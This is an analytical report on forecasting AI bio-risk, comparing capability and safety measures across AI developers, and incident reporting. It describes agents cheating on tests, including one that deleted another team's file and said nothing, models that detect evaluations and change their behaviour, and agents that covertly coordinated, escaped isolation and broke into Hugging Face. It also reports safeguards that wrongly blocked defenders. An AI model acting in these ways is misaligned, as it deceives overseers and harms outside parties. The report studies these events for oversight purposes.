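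In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The groups were roughly equal in size, so that is about four people compared with five. The trial therefore shows no sign of a large benefit from AI on the full set of tasks, but it had too few successes to rule out a moderate one.

Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* how the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict these results. The median forecast was 27% for the AI group and 12% for the other group. Virologists did worst, with medians of 40% and 30%, and superforecasters did best, with 16% and 8%, though these groups of forecasters were small. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners with lab work, whereas in the earlier study they had underestimated how well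 it would do on a test.

The trial may understate what AI can do for a determined person. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers noted that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the models. More than two-thirds of the questions on the virology test include an image, so these participants may not have used the ability on which the models had done well. Beginners may also get better at using AI if they have more than eight weeks. On computer-based biology tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI can bring people with limited training up to expert level or above.

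The same 77 people also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, which indirectly checks the 1.5% figure. The institute surveyed them no earlier than August 2025, at least four months after SecureBio published o3's results. If they had reacted as the first panel said it would, their estimates should have been near 1.5%, but the median was 0.3%, the same as before, and three-quarters of the group said 1% or less. The estimates were this low even though the new question was slightly broader, counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people.

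This comparison is limited because the second panel was a different group with a larger share of superforecasters, and some of its members may not have known about the test result. A survey of the original experts would show whether they changed their minds, and TIME reported in 2025 that the institute planned one. Until then, the most likely explanations are that people overestimate how much a hypothetical result would change their forecasts, or that the result seemed less alarming once an ordinary commercial model had achieved it.

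The trial modestly lowered estimates of the outbreak risk. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that if the trial were repeated, 7% of the AI group would complete the tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a future trial found that 25% of participants completed the tasks with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%.

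### How later forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, which it scored in 2025 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One question asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Across four questions on AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The same participants expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

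Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they expected faster AI progress than most.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
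| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, where Apollo's high-elicitation forecast of 66% was also too low. Epoch AI suggests that some people expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on a test associated with cyberattacks.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. It did, which gives a Brier score of 0.49. The ratings for cybersecurity (forecast at 60%) and model autonomy (65%) also rose. The average score for the three is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework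 that April. A regulator who wants to score forecasts about capability thresholds will need definitions that the developer can't change during the forecast period.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the public's was 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

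The next round showed why a question's wording matters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on that round, says the median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Experts who had expected governments not to intervene in AI until the 2030s were arguably wrong within days, but the order did not make them wrong on the question as written.

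Frequent surveys of human experts are slow and expensive, so the Forecasting Research Institute has begun using AI models instead. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard that combines four models' forecasts and makes some of them conditional on future scores on a general capability index. This could quickly show whether the forecasts change when a condition is met. It doesn't solve the problem of rare events. In September 2026, the models' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

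### Less trust, or earlier action?

The 1.5% estimate assumes that AI has already passed the virology test, so the experts' error about when that would happen does not directly undermine it. An expert can know a great deal about how epidemics start and very little about how fast language models improve. But experts who thought the test was beyond AI until the 2030s may have pictured a model that passed it as far more capable than o3, and able to help with much else. If so, the 1.5% describes the risk from a stronger model than the one that passed. The novices' results and the second panel's lower estimates both fit this explanation.

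The forecasting error is also weak evidence about whose view of the risk is right. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The people who predicted the laboratory trial best gave a median estimate of outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, but there were only 15 of them.

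The argument for earlier action depends less on the 1.5% figure. A government that had timed its safeguards by the median forecast would have planned them for the 2030s, at least five years after the test result. Safeguards also take time to build. The METR account estimates that recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

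Some safeguards would be worthwhile even if the experts were badly wrong about the size of the risk. Their estimates imply that safeguards would cut the annual risk in the influenza scenario by 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year. A reduction a tenth as large would still prevent 85, which could justify screening DNA orders. It would be a weaker argument for banning the publication of a capable model's weights, because a ban would also deprive researchers of a useful tool.

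In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Tying a trigger to a result avoids the experts' error, because nobody has to predict when the result will come. The virology test and the laboratory trial could trigger different duties. A high test score is easy to detect and comes early, so it is a reasonable point at which to require developers to build and try out safeguards. Evidence that novices succeed in the laboratory would justify stricter limits on release, but a trial takes months, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its own. The METR account proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, which several developers could easily share.

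## Common measures of capability and safety across developers

The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial could choose among several companies' models, so the results cannot show which company's models helped most. Finding that out would require running the same trial separately with each developer's models. Two developers' results are comparable only if the tasks, elicitation effort, tools available to the model, scoring and human baseline all match.

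The test setup, the scoring method and the human baseline can each change a result a lot. Apollo's forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differed by 33 points between a simple setup and the best available one. Scoring can matter even more. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 20% of its attempts. A developer that reports the average will report 20%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works has an 89% chance of reporting success (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The human baseline affects how alarming a score looks. On a virology test, o3 beat nearly all the individual experts but only matched the best team.

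### Two system cards, two indices

Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that AI will speed up AI research, and both now track their models' general progress with their own versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one scale. Anthropic calls its version AECI, and OpenAI calls its version OECI. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, put the model about 1.0 points above the trend of the company's earlier models, which had been gaining some 13.6 points a year. That was within the trend's margin of error, so the result gave no sign of acceleration. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes its own tests for self-improvement, and Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also covers OECI.

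Despite the family resemblance, a reader can't put the two side by side. Epoch's index assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

*σ*(*a*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Adding 10 to every *C* and every *D* leaves all the predictions unchanged. So does doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every *a*. The numbers therefore mean nothing until someone fixes the scale, for example by giving two well-known models set values, and a gain of 13.6 points a year on one scale could be 27.2 on another.

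Agreeing on a scale would be easy, but a company that computes its own capability index also chooses the tests and runs its models with its own tools. Outsiders often can't reproduce the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability. A capability index like this also has no human baseline, so a score of 150 doesn't show whether the model could replace a researcher.

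### METR's time horizon

METR avoids arbitrary units by measuring a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. There are more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The testers first try out a new model on a small separate set of tasks, choose the software that will run it, and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. They then make six attempts at each task in the main set, check for cheating, and fit a curve to the results. One way to write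 the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If *β* were 0.8 (an invented value), its chance of success would be 36% on tasks twice that long and 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes.

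The average success rate obscures large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Adding tasks would therefore provide more information than repeating attempts at the same ones. A comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon* pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where most of 2025's progress occurred. If a model solves seven of 14 tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±26 percentage points.

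METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was nearly five hours. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update that November. The update includes far longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The length of task that the best models can complete had been doubling every four months. The models did worse on the judgement tasks, where METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

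As a common measure, the time horizon does well on tasks, scoring and human baseline, but elicitation is harder to standardise. METR picks the software that suits each model, because a setup built for one company's model might handicap another's, so it comes closer to standardising effort than software. Coverage is also incomplete. After the May update, METR still had no estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

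Developers cite METR's time-horizon measure, but it is hard to find a decision that depended on it. Anthropic, in a text reposted by Ftrain, called it one of the most widely cited capability assessments, but in a study of how people use its coding tool. METR does prioritize models for which the estimate will help someone assess the risks of autonomous AI. OpenAI and Google have also published time horizons for their own internal work, which are much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80% reliability the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He extrapolated the METR figures from scores on Epoch's index, which may explain part of the gap. But METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that its human testers know about as much of the background as a new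 hire would.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from their internal safety tests of each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The tests covered behaviour such as deception, resistance to jailbreaks and willingness to help with misuse, but they did not evaluate dangerous capabilities.

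Neither company's models did better on every test. Anthropic found that o3 behaved well in its simulations, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3.

In OpenAI's test for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered far more of them and made more mistakes. Suppose one model declines 70 questions out of 100, gets 20 right and 10 wrong, and another declines 10, gets 50 right and 40 wrong. The first makes fewer errors but the second gives more correct answers, so whoever designs the score has to decide how to score a refusal before anyone can say which model did better.

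Each company also knew its own models much better than its competitor's and had built its tests while working on its own, so effort and familiarity were not equal across the two sets of models. All six models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their release. The exercise did show that two competitors could give each other this kind of access without first agreeing on a shared test.

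### The UK institute's trend reports

Government testers can get access to AI systems before release, and they don't compete with the companies they test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems over two years, in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The UK government plans to publish it regularly.

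The government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's experts could get past the safeguards of every system they tested. But universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, became harder to discover. The time this took AISI's experts rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. That time depends on the testers' skill. AISI's team probably had more practice by the time it attacked the newer model, in which case the real improvement was larger. The announcement also says that protection still varies across companies, which a regulator could not have learned from the companies' separate reports.

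AISI also publishes results for individual models between trend reports. Its main cyber tests are "ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into. According to *How good is Mythos?*, AISI ran Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a range called The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. A regulator can use these results to compare the two companies' models directly on the same attack, which their system cards can't provide.

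AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced a harder range, Zero Energy, whose designers had not deliberately left any way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the tests measured what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its tests and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test.

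These results distinguish the two new models from the older one, but not from each other. At 95% confidence, 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, and 11 out of 11 with a rate as low as 76%. All three models come from OpenAI, so the range does not yet offer a comparison across developers. AISI published the results on December 1, after both Astra models had been released. It may have shared them with OpenAI earlier, but the public record does not show whether they influenced any release decision.

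### Gray Swan's tracker

On the same day, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and keep the questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

The benchmark that attracted the most attention measures how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 test scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. For example, one agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not mention it.

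| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical safeguards broken in one attempt | Biological safeguards broken in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is clear without a statistical test, but the order among the models that cheated least is less certain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order also depends on which risk is measured. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

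The figures for weapons safeguards give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt works, and a determined attacker will make more than one. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 44% chance of getting through GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards at least once, and a 72% chance of getting through Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts are not independent, but Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

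Gray Swan can test a company's public models without permission, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, which helps, but a regulator might still prefer a tester that doesn't sell to developers. The tracker launched after the models in the table were released, so their developers could not have cited it when deciding to release them.

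### Anthropic's paper on pacing

The four measures so far concern what finished models do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on a measure available much earlier in a model's development. This was perplexity, another way of expressing the loss that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki also published the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

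Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where Kaplan (2026) published the company's own curve but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code, solve problems and behave like an assistant. The figures he gave for OpenAI's models, listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), illustrate this.

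| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but is well behind o3 in capability. Across three Anthropic models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, capability rose from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss.

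Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains or evaluates the model, and that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Anthropic instead wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It says it will share data with OpenAI and others.

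The comparability problem also affects the two companies' loss curves. Each company measured loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Using the same data would not make losses per token comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, for a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, so the second looks worse even though both predict the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies.

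Deliberate gaming is harder to rule out. Larsen and his co-authors give the example of a developer that trains a model never to write the letter Z. Even if the model were extremely capable, it would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text with a Z in it. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones, and in some cases it may be unclear whether a change counts as gaming. They still support the proposal as a baseline that developers could amend as people found its weaknesses.

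### Do shared tests last?

Any fixed test will become less useful as models improve. SWE-bench Verified was one of the most quoted measures of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI said it had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses SWE-bench Verified as an example of agents obtaining information that the task was not supposed to give them. Zero Energy, which was AISI's hardest range, may lose its usefulness even faster. Its first results went from no successes to a perfect score in one generation of models, which leaves no room to measure improvement in the next.

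The usual remedy is to replace the tasks, as METR and AISI have both done. This costs money and interrupts the record, because scores on the new tasks can't be compared with scores on the old ones. METR addressed this by re-estimating older models' time horizons on its larger suite, and a regulator could require similar re-estimates whenever a test changes. Keeping a test that has become too easy would preserve continuity but make every new model look equally good.

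A shared test also gives developers something to train for. According to the comment about METR's 14 tasks, training on hacking challenges and machine-learning code would by itself lengthen a model's horizon. This may not matter much for capability tests, since a model that has learned to hack by practising on hacking challenges can hack. It matters more for safety tests, because a developer could train a model not to cheat in situations that resemble Gray Swan's scenarios and leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. Private questions make that harder, and a large gap between a model's results on private and public versions of a test would be a warning sign.

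A test score is also only a lower bound on ability, because better elicitation might raise it. A common measure does not remove this problem, but it means testers make a similar effort with each model, so any remaining error is less likely to favour one developer. Safety tests can similarly overstate how safe a model is. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and described the rates it found as lower bounds, because the monitor misses some cases.

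High scores can also mislead. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie at the top of its index. Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

This gives some support to the fear that a single official measure would stop the search for better ones. If the law had adopted Epoch's index, a developer would have had little reason to find out that it missed a difference of 17 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks that monitoring and the share of development work done by AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier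 labs* proposes publishing figures on both, along with how the company divides its computing power. A regulator could make a few common tests compulsory, set a date for reviewing them, and leave developers free to add their own.

### When the model suspects a test

All of these measures rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere, which is becoming less plausible. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test (summarised in AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

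Let *s* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, *r*₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and *r*₀ its rate when it suspects nothing. The tester observes

*s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₀

but wants to know *r*₀, which is the better guide to ordinary use. Suppose two developers' models both misbehave 10% of the time when they suspect nothing, and never when they suspect a test. If one suspects a test in 96% of runs and the other in 40%, their scores will be 0.4% and 6%. The first looks 15 times as safe, and the entire difference comes from its being better at spotting tests. So a common measure can have identical tasks, tools and scoring and still rank developers wrongly.

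That example is deliberately extreme. A model can consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is one, and can reach that conclusion without acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on it by examining their internal workings for signs that suspicion of a test shaped a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offered little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can work back from the observed rate to *r*₀.

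A clean test result deserves much less weight if the model suspected that it was being tested. Bad results are less affected. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, attacked real people outside the exercise. In replays, the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

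Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by making sure the tools return believable data, and they could publish how often the model suspected a test next to every score. They can also look at what models do outside tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, where mistakes have real consequences. But outsiders learn about a failure found this way only if the company reports it.

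## Reporting incidents and near misses: two cases from July 2026

US airlines faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when a carrier that learned of a danger had no way to warn the others. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA flight to Washington misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The pilots had told United, which warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

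### How near-miss reporting works in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA still runs the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and receives reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

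NASA's analysts may call a reporter with questions. They then return the identifying part of the form as proof of filing and remove any other details that would identify the reporter. FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who filed within ten days can normally avoid the penalty, though the violation still goes on record. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years can't claim it.

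NASA sends alerts to whoever can fix a hazard, such as an airport or a manufacturer, and publishes the anonymised reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can compel people to hand over evidence, and it publishes its findings. US law bars the use of the board's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages.

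### What the proposals for AI borrow

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It treats the choices aviation made (whether to include near misses, whether reports go to a regulator, whether reporters stay anonymous) as separate decisions for designers of AI reporting systems. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log cases of AI agents misbehaving and to investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

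The proposal with the most political weight is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report recommends a system for reporting adverse events, on the grounds that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure. Regulators could act on many of the incident reports under their existing powers, and the incident reports would show where new powers are needed. The California report also recommends that legislators be able to revise the thresholds that determine who must report.

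These proposals borrow aviation's central idea, that somebody outside the company should collect reports. They resemble the FAA's bargain with pilots less closely, because pilots report their own mistakes in return for personal protection, whereas the reporter in AI would usually be a company. The nearest equivalent for individual employees is the whistleblower protection that Bommasani and colleagues also recommend. Their summary describes adverse-event reporting as a way to monitor AI after deployment, but both cases from July 2026 happened during tests.

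### Why a report needs a count of exposure

Suppose one developer reports 12 near misses in 2,000 test runs, a rate of 0.6%, and another reports 30 in 50,000, a rate of 0.06%. The second developer reported more near misses, but its rate is a tenth of the first's. A regulator who saw only the totals would penalise it for testing more.

Dividing by the number of runs still leaves two unknowns. The rate that a developer reports is roughly

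*r* = *p* × *d* × *w*

where *p* is the true rate of near misses, *d* is the share that the developer detects, and *w* is the share of those that it chooses to report. A careful developer might have *p* = 0.1% and detect and report 90% at each step, for a reported rate of 0.081%. A careless one might have *p* = 0.5%, detect a fifth of its near misses and report half of those, for a rate of 0.05%. The careless developer has five times as many near misses and looks safer. For the same reason NASA warns that its own figures, which come from volunteers, cannot show how often a problem occurs.

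Regulators could therefore ask developers how they searched as well as what they found. Public databases are little help with this, since they mostly collect events that have already reached the news. For example, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers three break-ins that Anthropic had announced a month before.

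### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

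| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | One internal team at OpenAI |
| July 4–8 | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the tests | OpenAI's security staff, who did not see the wider pattern |
| July 10–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face soon detects an intruder but not its source |
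| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public and law enforcement |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and announces its involvement | Everyone |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports | Everyone |

The observation in late May resembles the United crew's near miss, and it too came about six weeks before the accident. United warned its own pilots, but the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Their staff accidentally cleared the board when they rebuilt the service, and agents had set up a new one by the end of the day the tests resumed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a plan to centralise the company's response to incidents.

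Hugging Face disclosed the attack before it knew whose model had carried it out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes a problem that outsiders could hardly have learned about from a safety policy. When the company's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, safeguards that developers present as a protection against cyberattacks blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company ended up using an open-weight model on its own computers.

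In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The team's alert was internal, but it came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network. A week after the statement, OpenAI (2026) added details, including that the models had used four accounts on other online services. Neither the statement nor its updates mentioned the message board. On July 24, as industry executives demanded more details, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date.

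METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave outsiders the first independent account of how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

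The explanation for the break-in also changed. In July, OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the test solutions. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the automated scorer operated. Many agents already had the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI confirmed that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

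METR accepted no payment, apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. The terms let OpenAI remove any non-public information beyond a general description of the scope and terms. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also said that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in and that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that it stood by its findings.

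The larger limitation was scope. OpenAI and METR left out the earlier events in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the incident. METR could therefore explain why agents attacked Hugging Face but not why OpenAI missed the warning in May. An aviation accident investigator would have wanted to examine both.

The total number of agents is also vague. METR wrote that the tests launched "tens of thousands." If there were 20,000, then 3.5% joined the attack, and if there were 90,000, fewer than 1% did. Neither percentage is a rate of independent failures, because the agents recruited each other. A regulator might reasonably count the event as one incident, as 700, or as one failure of isolation with 700 consequences, so a reporting form would have to specify which count to use.

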